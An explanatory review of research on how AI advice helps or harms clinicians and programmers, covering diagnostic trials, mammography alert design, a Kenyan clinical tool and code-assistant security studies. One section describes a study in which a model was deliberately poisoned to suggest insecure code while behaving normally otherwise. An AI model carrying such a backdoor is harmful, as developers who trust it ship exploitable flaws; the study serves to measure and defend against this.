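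The averages also dilute the effect because half the cases carried the same advice in both groups. If the planted errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the 18.3-point difference becomes about 37 points on those three cases. Both groups saw the same cases, so case difficulty doesn't distort this estimate of B + H. But the trial, later published in *NEJM AI*, had no unaided group, so it can't show how much of the total is B and how much is H. If accuracy with right advice was 90.5%, accuracy with wrong advice was about 54%. If these physicians would have been right 85% of the time alone, H is about 31 points and B about 5. If they would have been right 60% of the time alone, H is about 6 and B about 30, and the trial mostly measured what doctors lose when they don't get good advice.

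Another objection to the trial is that wrong information from any source has this effect. Sánchez cites some evidence for this, an experiment in which researchers attributed the same incorrect advice either to an AI or to a human expert, and physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount. If that holds generally, "automation bias" is the wrong name for what happened in Pakistan, because the physicians were responding as people do to bad advice from any plausible source, not showing special deference to a machine.

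The objection changes what an assistant should be compared with, but it doesn't change the harm, since B and H are defined without reference to who gives the advice. A doctor without ChatGPT asks a colleague or looks something up, and those sources are sometimes wrong too, so the fair baseline for an assistant may be a doctor's accuracy with ordinary sources, errors included. The objection also casts doubt on remedies that try to make doctors suspicious of machines in particular.

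The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. It does not show that the training was useless, because every participant had it and an untrained group might have done worse. Other evidence is thin. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a year-long survey of 372 senior medical students who used AI under supervision. Students who used it more later reported more AI literacy, and those who reported more AI literacy also reported better critical thinking, but the students were rating themselves. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they have had such training. That could mean they have learned to tell good advice from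 bad, but it could equally mean they have learned to use the model more, in which case harm would rise along with benefit.

In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

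A second opinion from other models could separate benefit from harm, but the overall score doesn't show that it did. When half the advice is wrong, ignoring the assistant is a good policy. Physicians who are right 75% of the time alone, and who switch to the assistant's answer in 40% of disagreements, would score 65% with it and ten points higher if they ignored it. A nudge that only made them warier could produce the whole 7.6-point gain, yet lower their accuracy with an assistant that is right 90% of the time. Separate scores for the three sound cases and the three altered ones would show whether the second opinion helped physicians tell good advice from bad or only made them warier.

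### A biased model measured against a baseline

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured clinicians' unaided accuracy. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them cases of acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They saw two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a normal model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

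The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray regions behind each prediction. For the biased model, the maps highlighted bone, which shows signs of age, rather than the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that her team had expected clinicians to notice.

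| Model | Change from 73.0% baseline, prediction only | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The 11.3-point loss is measured from how clinicians performed alone, so unlike the mammography gap, it includes no missing benefit. Most of it came from lower specificity, as clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. But these rows compare a better model with a worse one, and neither was necessarily right or wrong every time. For example, an 80-year-old may well have pneumonia. Any correct predictions by the biased model would have offset some of its harm, so the true H is probably larger than 11.3 points. Any errors by the normal model would likewise have offset some of its benefit, so the true B is probably larger than 2.9.

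A hospital would need the normal model to read about four cases to make up for each case the biased model reads. The biased model also consistently errs in one direction. A clinic with many elderly patients would see these errors one after another, a pattern that the average hides.

Explanations clearly didn't restore accuracy in this experiment, but the figures leave open whether they helped a little, so the usual summary that they failed is too conclusive. With heat maps, the gain from the normal model was larger and the loss from the biased one smaller, as a designer trying to separate benefit from harm would want. The reduction in harm was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so heat maps could have made the harm a quarter worse or removed nearly two thirds of it. The experiment does rule out the hope that a glaringly irrelevant explanation would put most clinicians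 on their guard.

### Students who gained nothing from correct explanations

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most lopsided result. The researchers divided 111 medical students who had not begun their main clinical training into three equal groups and gave each group 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. One group got no explanations, another got correct AI explanations, and the third got misleading explanations that often went from true premises to a false conclusion. Accuracy was 21% with no explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones, according to *Study*, a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026).

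This study included an unaided group and gave everyone the same questions, so B and H can be measured directly. B is 2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and H is 12. Taken at face value, these estimates mean an assistant would have to be right 86% of the time to break even. Teng and colleagues conclude that for such learners the harm of AI falsehoods is "more potent and robust" than the benefit of correct guidance.

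The baseline makes that hard to accept as a general finding. Examination questions of this type commonly offer about five options, so 21% is roughly what guessing would produce. Solan also reports that the wrong option promoted by the misleading explanation made up 25% of the errors in the unaided group and 70% in the misled group. As a share of all answers, that is 20% and 64%, so the explanations raised the option's share by 44 points. Only 12 of those points came from right answers. The other 32 came from students exchanging one wrong answer for another, which H does not count.

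Students who were guessing should have been as easy to lead to the right answer as to a wrong one, but they gained only two of a possible 79 points. Fluency can't explain this, because the explanations were similar in length and format and raised confidence equally, from 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed more plainly to one option than the correct ones did. Ong and colleagues suggest that ready-made answers discourage active learning, and note that nobody supervised the students. That could explain why students learned little, but not why they readily copied wrong answers and not right ones.

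A larger experiment found a more even effect. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 257 medical students in China on 15 prescribing questions each, with advice from GPT-4o that was right 73% of the time. The errors were the model's own. Students assigned probabilities to five treatments, then revised those probabilities after seeing the advice. Compared with a recommendation alone, adding an explanation raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. These figures are the changes in B and H from adding an explanation, not B and H themselves. They resemble the effect of written reasons on lay people looking at moles.

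Explanations also made the students worse at telling right advice from wrong. Their beliefs shifted more when the AI explained wrong advice than when it explained right advice. Khanna and colleagues then tried showing the AI's probabilities, a common remedy that Dratsch had also suggested for mammography. This backfired, as explanations added 6.6 points of harm when the model presented its top two choices with percentages, compared with 3.1 when it simply recommended one. The researchers think that the percentages left students unsure and the explanation then resolved their doubt, rightly or wrongly.

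Students also can't easily tell afterwards whether an AI's advice helped or harmed them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 students ranked diagnoses before and after using an AI. Accuracy improved for 65 and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they seem to have known that it had changed their minds, but not whether their answers had improved.

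### Step-by-step reasoning and ranked lists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the best candidate for separating benefit from harm among practising doctors. In late 2025, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz in their own words, using a short description and one or two scans for each case. One group worked alone. The others also saw output from GPT-4, already an old model by then, with its errors left in. The output came in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

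| Format | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no assistance | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

A range in the last two columns means the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues infer that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to trust the model.

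The table supports that claim only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. If reading the steps had exposed the model's mistakes, the rate should have dropped. People did strikingly badly with the list, which was meant to make them consider alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. This fits older research on fault trees, diagrams of possible causes, in which people overlooked whatever the diagram omitted.

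Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning also came from the model's own accuracy. The model was right on 16 cases when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, and 13 when it ranked five diagnoses. If the list's first choice had been right on three more cases, and radiologists had followed it at their usual rate, their accuracy would have risen by about seven points, which is most of the 9.7-point gap between the list and step-by-step groups. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference with a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, and it still favoured step-by-step reasoning over both other formats. But the advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases on which all formats were equally right or equally wrong.

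The second check in effect measures benefit, and is weaker evidence about harm than it seems. On those cases radiologists were right 77.6% of the time alone, 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with the ranked list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, which are gains of about 12, 18 and 16 percentage points. When the list's first choice was wrong, people followed it at least 63% of the time, so they could not have reached 95.8% if the set had included more than an occasional wrong case. On this evidence, replacing the list with step-by-step reasoning reduced the benefit by about a tenth and cut the following of wrong advice by more than half.

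That does not show that the benefit can be separated from the harm, because following wrong advice is not the same as being harmed by it, and the wrong cases were not alike. Some radiologists who agreed with a wrong diagnosis would have made the same mistake without the advice. The list was wrong on seven cases and the reasoning on four, so the list's errors may have included more plausible ones.

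If the benefit on the shared cases applies to all the others, the formula for net gain gives rough values for H of 16 points for the single diagnosis, 27 for the list and 5 for the reasoning. The low value for reasoning is encouraging but too uncertain to rely on. The overall gain from step-by-step reasoning has a margin of error of seven points either way, which becomes 35 points for H because the model was wrong on only one case in five. To find out whether the format itself protects people, researchers would have to present the same diagnoses, right and wrong, in all three formats.

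## Medical systems that limit when the assistant speaks

The experiments described so far varied what doctors saw, such as a bare prediction, a heat map or a chain of reasoning. Another approach restricts when the advice appears or which way it can change a decision. If an AI can only add a warning after a doctor has found nothing wrong, it can't lead her to dismiss a tumour she has already found. The largest test of this idea comes from breast screening.

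### An alert that waits for the radiologist

In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either sees something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The radiologists could use their ordinary software or a viewer made by Vara, a company that employs some of the study's authors.

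The viewer labelled scans as normal if the AI rated them among the least suspicious 57%. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing at first. If the radiologist then called such a scan normal, an alert marked the suspicious region, and she had to accept or reject the alert. The viewer gave no advice on the scans in between.

When at least one of the two radiologists used the viewer, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did. That is an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). Recalls were 37.4 per 1,000 with the viewer and 38.3 without, a difference that chance could explain.

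These figures depend on a statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose their software scan by scan, and some used the AI viewer to read the scans labelled normal, then switched to the ordinary software for the rest. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with the viewer and 38.4 without it. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for which radiologists had read each scan and whether the AI had labelled it normal. Their checks suggest that the correction worked, but random assignment would have been more convincing.

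Radiologists saw the alert on 2,233 scans and accepted it on 1,077. That led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist could have caught some of them. Still, 204 cancers among the 260,739 women in the AI group is 0.8 per 1,000, so the alert could account for most of the increase in detection.

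### What a one-way alert can change

| Woman | Radiologist's first reading | Possible effect of the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Has cancer | Suspicious | None |
| Has cancer | Normal | Corrects a miss |
| No cancer | Normal | Causes a false alarm |
| No cancer | Suspicious | None |

The alert appears only after a reading of "normal", so it can't make a radiologist abandon a cancer she has found. If the AI overlooks a cancer, no alert appears and her reading stands. So for women with cancer, the AI helps when it is right and does no harm when it is wrong, provided that the radiologist's first reading is as careful as it would have been without the AI. For women without cancer, the alert can cause false alarms but can't correct those the radiologist raises herself.

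The design therefore limits the harm to the less serious kind of error, recalling women who do not have cancer. In PRAIM, that harm was modest. Of the 541 women recalled after an alert, 337 did not have cancer, or 1.7 for each cancer found, compared with about 5.7 under ordinary double reading. The AI's high threshold for alerts helped, as did the consensus conference, after which only about half the accepted alerts led to a recall.

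Some of the cancers found may also have been harmless. Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which do not always become invasive. A woman whose condition would never have harmed her gains nothing from the diagnosis and may have surgery because of it, but her case still counts as a success when the measure is the number of cancers found.

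The proviso about the first reading may not hold. A radiologist who expects an alert to catch her mistakes may look less closely and miss more of the cancers that the AI also misses. PRAIM can't show whether this happened, because the researchers could measure reading times only in the AI viewer. A stricter design keeps the AI's output away from the first two readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI acted as an independent third reader and sent suspicious scans to the consensus conference. The radiologists did not see its results while reading, but knowing it was there could still have made them less careful.

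### False reassurance from the normal label

PRAIM's other function works in the opposite direction. The radiologist sees the label before she reads the scan, and it can only reassure her. If she trusts it, she will raise fewer false alarms, but she may also overlook a cancer.

The AI computed its labels for every woman, including those whose radiologists used the ordinary software, so the scans it labelled normal can be roughly compared across the two groups.

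| Scans labelled normal | Read with the AI viewer | Read without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

If cancer was equally common in the two columns, radiologists using the viewer found about 45% fewer of the cancers that the AI had labelled normal. The small British experiment with breast-screening readers found almost the same proportional drop on cancers its AI had missed. The match may be luck, because with so few cancers the PRAIM figures are compatible with a drop from almost nothing to about 70%. The figures also do not account for differences between the radiologists in the two columns, and some radiologists in the right-hand column may have seen the label in their worklist before switching software. If the label had reassured radiologists,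 they should also have sent fewer of these scans to the consensus conference, but they did not.

Even if the whole drop is real, it amounts to about 16 missed cancers, because radiologists would have found 36 instead of 20 at the other group's rate. The alert led them to find as many as 204. The harm when the label is wrong would then be large, because radiologists would miss close to half of the cancers they would have found unaided. The total harm would be small only because the AI so rarely labels a cancer normal. The label's safety would therefore depend on the AI's accuracy, whereas the alert would protect a correct finding however bad the AI was.

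### Cancers that appear between screenings

Cancers that everyone misses at screening are found later, often as interval cancers, which are diagnosed before the next scheduled screening. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two or three years of follow-up to count them. That count is already available from MASAI, a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden.

MASAI's design was less restrictive. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Most women's scans were therefore read by one radiologist instead of two. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which took part in the trial. A radiologist reading alone could take an unmarked scan as a sign that nothing was wrong.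 If such false reassurance did serious harm, the number of interval cancers should have risen.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arms of the trial. Sánchez gives the rates as 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI may have reduced interval cancers by as much as 35% or increased them by as much as 18%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared by screening, was 98.5% in both arms. Radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

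This is good evidence that the AI's mistakes did not outweigh its help, but a total can't show whether the AI misled some radiologists while helping others more. The benefit is also less certain than the detection rate suggests. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

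### Interrupting clinicians in Kenya

A one-way alert is easy to define for a screening radiologist, who answers one yes-or-no question, but harder to define in general practice. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' electronic notes in the background. Whenever an officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the tool returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow is a notice the officer may open, and red is a pop-up she must acknowledge before going on. She can then change her plan or keep it.

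The tool limits when it gives advice more than whether that advice is to add or withdraw care. A red alert may lead an officer to order a missing test, but it may also lead the officer to drop an antibiotic the patient needed. The design doesn't protect correct decisions the way PRAIM's alert does.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. Physicians rated the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which group each visit came from. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer in every 14 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

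The alerts had little effect until Penda pushed clinicians to act on them. In the first month, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, and chance could explain both. Clinicians were leaving red alerts unresolved about as often as colleagues who could not see them. Penda then sent in coaches and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers, and the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The ranking ignored whether each alert was right, so the campaign may have made clinicians more likely to follow bad alerts as well as good ones, though Penda had reviewed the red alerts beforehand and found them generally sound.

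Setting the threshold for an alert was also hard. When the tool interrupted too readily, clinicians began to ignore it, so Penda made it more lenient about gaps in the patient's history. But a higher threshold leaves more errors without an alert. Penda had added the green tick because clinicians kept waiting in case an alert was on its way. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits that ended green for diagnosis, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those that ended green for treatment. The error rates after a final red were 46% and 68%, so the colours were informative, but a clinician who reads green as "correct" will often be mistaken.

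### How often the alerts do harm

Korom and colleagues found no case in which AI Consult's advice had actively harmed a patient, but they relied on 12 safety reports, which staff file only when they notice something wrong. An earlier version of the tool gave feedback when clinicians asked for it, and Penda's own audit of 100 cases from that version found no unsafe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from the same version and found actively harmful recommendations in 115. Of these, 67 appeared in the clinician's final notes. In 118 cases, the risk in the clinician's original notes had been fully removed by the end. Some of the 67 may have matched what the clinician already planned, but less than two risks removed for each harmful recommendation in the final notes is an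 uncomfortably low ratio for a safety tool.

The newer version's alerts seem better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. At those rates, clinicians ignored good alerts far more often than they followed bad ones.

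The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and measured whether they did better when their clinicians had the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had it and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes as better when clinicians had the tool. Some patients surely benefited. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri referred a child to a specialist after an alert. She said the child would otherwise "have just gone home". But treatment failures were too rare for a trial of this size to detect a modest effect. The trial also began four days after the previous study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the control group may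 already have learned from the tool.

Another possibility is that the tool improves the notes more than the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers examined a patient and wrote a plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. Physicians who had examined the same patients themselves saw little or no improvement. Neither a reviewer nor a model working only from the notes can account for a symptom that nobody wrote down.

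The Nigerian study also tested whether health workers who had already written a plan could filter the advice that followed. The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers, who had learned in training that the feedback might be flawed, followed about a third of the recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Agreement with a physician is an imperfect measure of quality, but laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections did not show better treatment either.

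### Advice before or after the doctor's own answer

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the order directly. They gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The other answered using conventional resources, such as medical databases and Google, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise. Physicians scored 85% with the AI first and 82% with it second. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion. As with the skin photographs, the order made no clear difference to overall accuracy. The confidence interval for the 3-point gap ran from 1.7 points in favour of showing the AI's opinion second to 7.6 points in favour of showing it first.

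The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most to a patient. Making doctors answer first may therefore reduce the benefit. It is unclear whether it also reduces harm, because Everett and colleagues do not report results separately for cases the AI got wrong.

When physicians in the second group revised their answers, 52 cases improved, 12 got worse and 83 stayed the same on a four-point score for diagnosis and next steps. The gains totalled 102 points and the losses 13. These totals come close to measuring benefit and counterfactual harm, and the benefit was much larger. But the AI alone scored close to 90%, so physicians saw few serious errors from it, and the ratio of gains to losses reflects the AI's accuracy as well as the physicians' judgment.

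Asking the doctor first had an unexpected drawback, because the AI saw her answer too. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI was instructed to disregard her answer, but its list contained all three of her original diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it hadn't. An assistant that repeats a doctor's mistake gives her false confirmation and cannot correct her. The remedy is to have the AI form its opinion before it receives hers, even if she sees the AI's opinion only after giving her own.

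A Spanish experiment that did not limit when the assistant could speak shows the value of reporting results separately for wrong advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an assistant displayed suggestions throughout 13 physicians' conversations with simulated patients. The physicians' top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for physicians who did not see it. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, and it is much smaller than 55.8%, which would be the result of a simple count of overreliance. Repeating the comparison with suggestions withheld until the physician had answered would show how much protection the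 delay gives.

### Performance after the AI is switched off

These measures all concern decisions made while the AI is running. Harm can also build up slowly, if people who work with an AI become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen. Like PRAIM's alert, it can add a finding but can't remove one, though it marks growths while the doctor is still looking.

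The AI clearly helps while it is on. Sánchez describes two randomized trials in which it raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, but in only 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after. The study covered 19 endoscopists and 1,443 procedures, and the drop of 6.0 percentage points had a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

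The study's weakness is that it wasn't randomized. The two periods fell at different times of year, and the patients may have differed. Once the AI was in use, the procedures done without it may no longer have been typical. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several differences and still found lower detection, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. A comparison over the same six months with endoscopists who never received the AI would have accounted for the seasons and any general trend. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal and points out that it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. The endoscopists may have paid less attention once they were used to having help, which would be easier to reverse.

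If the loss is real, the usual measurements would miss it, because they assume unaided accuracy is fixed. Suppose an endoscopist used to find adenomas in 28% of patients, and now finds them in 22% without the AI and 36% with it. An experiment run today would measure a gain of 14 percentage points from the AI, although with it she is only 8 points better than she used to be. Whether patients gain overall depends on how often the AI is available. If detection rises by 9 to 14 points when the AI is on and falls by 6 when it is off, the AI would need to be on for roughly 30% to 40% of procedures to break even.

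Penda's clinicians, by contrast, seemed to improve. During the study, the share of their visits in which the AI's first check rated some part of the notes red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% among colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. An alert that follows a person's own attempt may teach more than a mark that appears while she is still looking, and programmers who accept suggested code face a similar risk of losing practice. But the AI was grading Penda's notes, so clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that it would rate well, and Korom and colleagues did not test them with the tool switched off.

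## Programmers using code assistants, with and without automatic checks

Programming is a promising place to look for benefit without harm because a programmer can run suggested code at once, and a computer can reject many wrong programs before anyone relies on them. A doctor, by contrast, may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. However, many experiments with programmers concern security flaws, which running the code seldom reveals because a program with such a flaw usually works well until somebody attacks it.

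### Two early experiments that seem to disagree

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, five short tasks in which security mistakes are easy to make. Thirty-three participants could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and the other 14 could not. Everyone could search the web.

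| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting and decrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Opening files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Formatting a number, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

On the first four tasks, participants with the assistant gave secure answers 14 to 22 percentage points less often than those without it, so the assistant was below break-even accuracy for security. Its code often worked, which made the flaws hard to notice. One participant wrote tests for a signing function it suggested and submitted the function after it passed, although it was insecure.

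People with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure than people without it did, on every task. Among those with the assistant, people who wrote insecure file-handling code rated their trust in it at 4.0 on average, while those who wrote secure code rated it at 1.5. Distrust may have led people to write more secure code, or people who already knew about file security may have both distrusted the assistant and written better code.

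The study's evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. The 43% figure represents six people in a group of 14. When Perry and colleagues adjusted for training and experience, the effect across all tasks was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and no individual task's effect remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller harm. In the study, 58 students had two weeks to write eleven functions (pieces of code that each do one job) for a shopping list program in C. Half had an assistant that suggested the next few lines as they typed. Among functions that compiled (could be translated into a runnable program), severe flaws per line were at most 10% more frequent with the assistant (p = 0.04).

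Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. To sign a message securely, a programmer has to know that some popular libraries are unsafe. A programmer who searches the web may come across a warning, but one who gets an answer from an assistant has little reason to look. In C, the usual danger is careless handling of memory, a mistake students also make without an assistant. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm in their own C task either.

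The students in the shopping-list experiment also wrote insecure code without the assistant. Functions that compiled had about two severe flaws each on average, with or without it. This low baseline left little room for harm, as with the physicians who were right 11.5% of the time alone. The assistant also contributed less. Students in the assisted group wrote 60% of the code themselves, and that code contained 63% of the flaws, so the suggestions were about as flawed as the students' own work.

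Flaws per line doesn't show the total number of flaws, which was higher with the assistant because people wrote more code. They produced 204 functions that compiled, with 451 severe flaws, while the other group produced 139, with 290. Code quality was about the same, but anyone responsible for all the code written with the assistant would have 56% more severe flaws to find.

### An assistant altered to suggest insecure code

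In both experiments the assistant's suggestions varied from person to person, so the results combine benefit and harm. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues isolated the harm by altering a model to suggest known flaws in three tasks. Of the thirty professional developers who took part, ten had no assistant, ten had one that completed code they had begun, and ten had one that wrote code from a description. Because the advice on the relevant lines was meant to be wrong, H can be estimated by how much less secure the assisted groups' code was than the unassisted group's.

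| Part of the program | Secure with no assistant | Secure with completion | Secure with generation | H, completion (points) | H, generation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 56% | 20% | 0% | 36 | 56 |
| Encryption method | 89% | 70% | 20% | 19 | 69 |
| Database query | 10% | 20% | 10% | −10 | 0 |
| System command | 80% | 50% | 30% | 30 | 50 |

The database query shows why overreliance and harm should be counted separately. Nine of the ten developers with the generating assistant used its flawed query, so overreliance was 90%. But nine of the ten developers without an assistant also wrote an insecure query, so the measured harm was zero.

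Averaged over the four rows, harm was 44 points with the generating assistant and 19 with the completing one. This large difference doesn't establish that the completing assistant is better designed, because the experiment included no comparable test of right advice. Developers may have used the completing assistant less, in which case they would also have benefited less when it was right. The percentages are also rough because each group had only ten people.

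Expertise helped only somewhat. Security specialists using the generating assistant adopted 11 of 16 planted flaws, and the other developers adopted 22 of 24. A model altered this way works normally on other requests, so developers can't tell from good experience with it that it has been altered. This is the worst case of an assistant that tries to mislead. About 92% of those who answered a follow-up to the researchers' survey had not been familiar with such attacks.

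### What recent assistants produce

More recent experiments find less difference between people with and without an assistant. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), 159 freelance developers built a small program with user logins, using the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Security did not differ significantly between the groups, but more experienced developers wrote more secure code.

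In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professionals completed tasks both with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, especially on harder tasks. Nobody wrote a fully secure solution with or without it, though they knew that the researchers would assess security, and many did not realise that their code was insecure. Because no unaided solution was fully secure, Copilot could not lower that number, and the study can't show whether it introduced more flaws into programs that already had some.

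Coding agents plan a program, write its files and run it with little supervision. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) cites a survey of over 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used such agents daily at work. It also explains that if an agent follows an insecure pattern already present in a company's code, each flaw becomes a template for more.

Agents' programs usually work but are often insecure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) reports this for six leading agents on 450 tasks that described what the software should do and left security to the agent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes another test, SecureVibeBench, with 105 tasks based on real flaws in open-source projects. The best combination of agent and model produced a solution that was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time.

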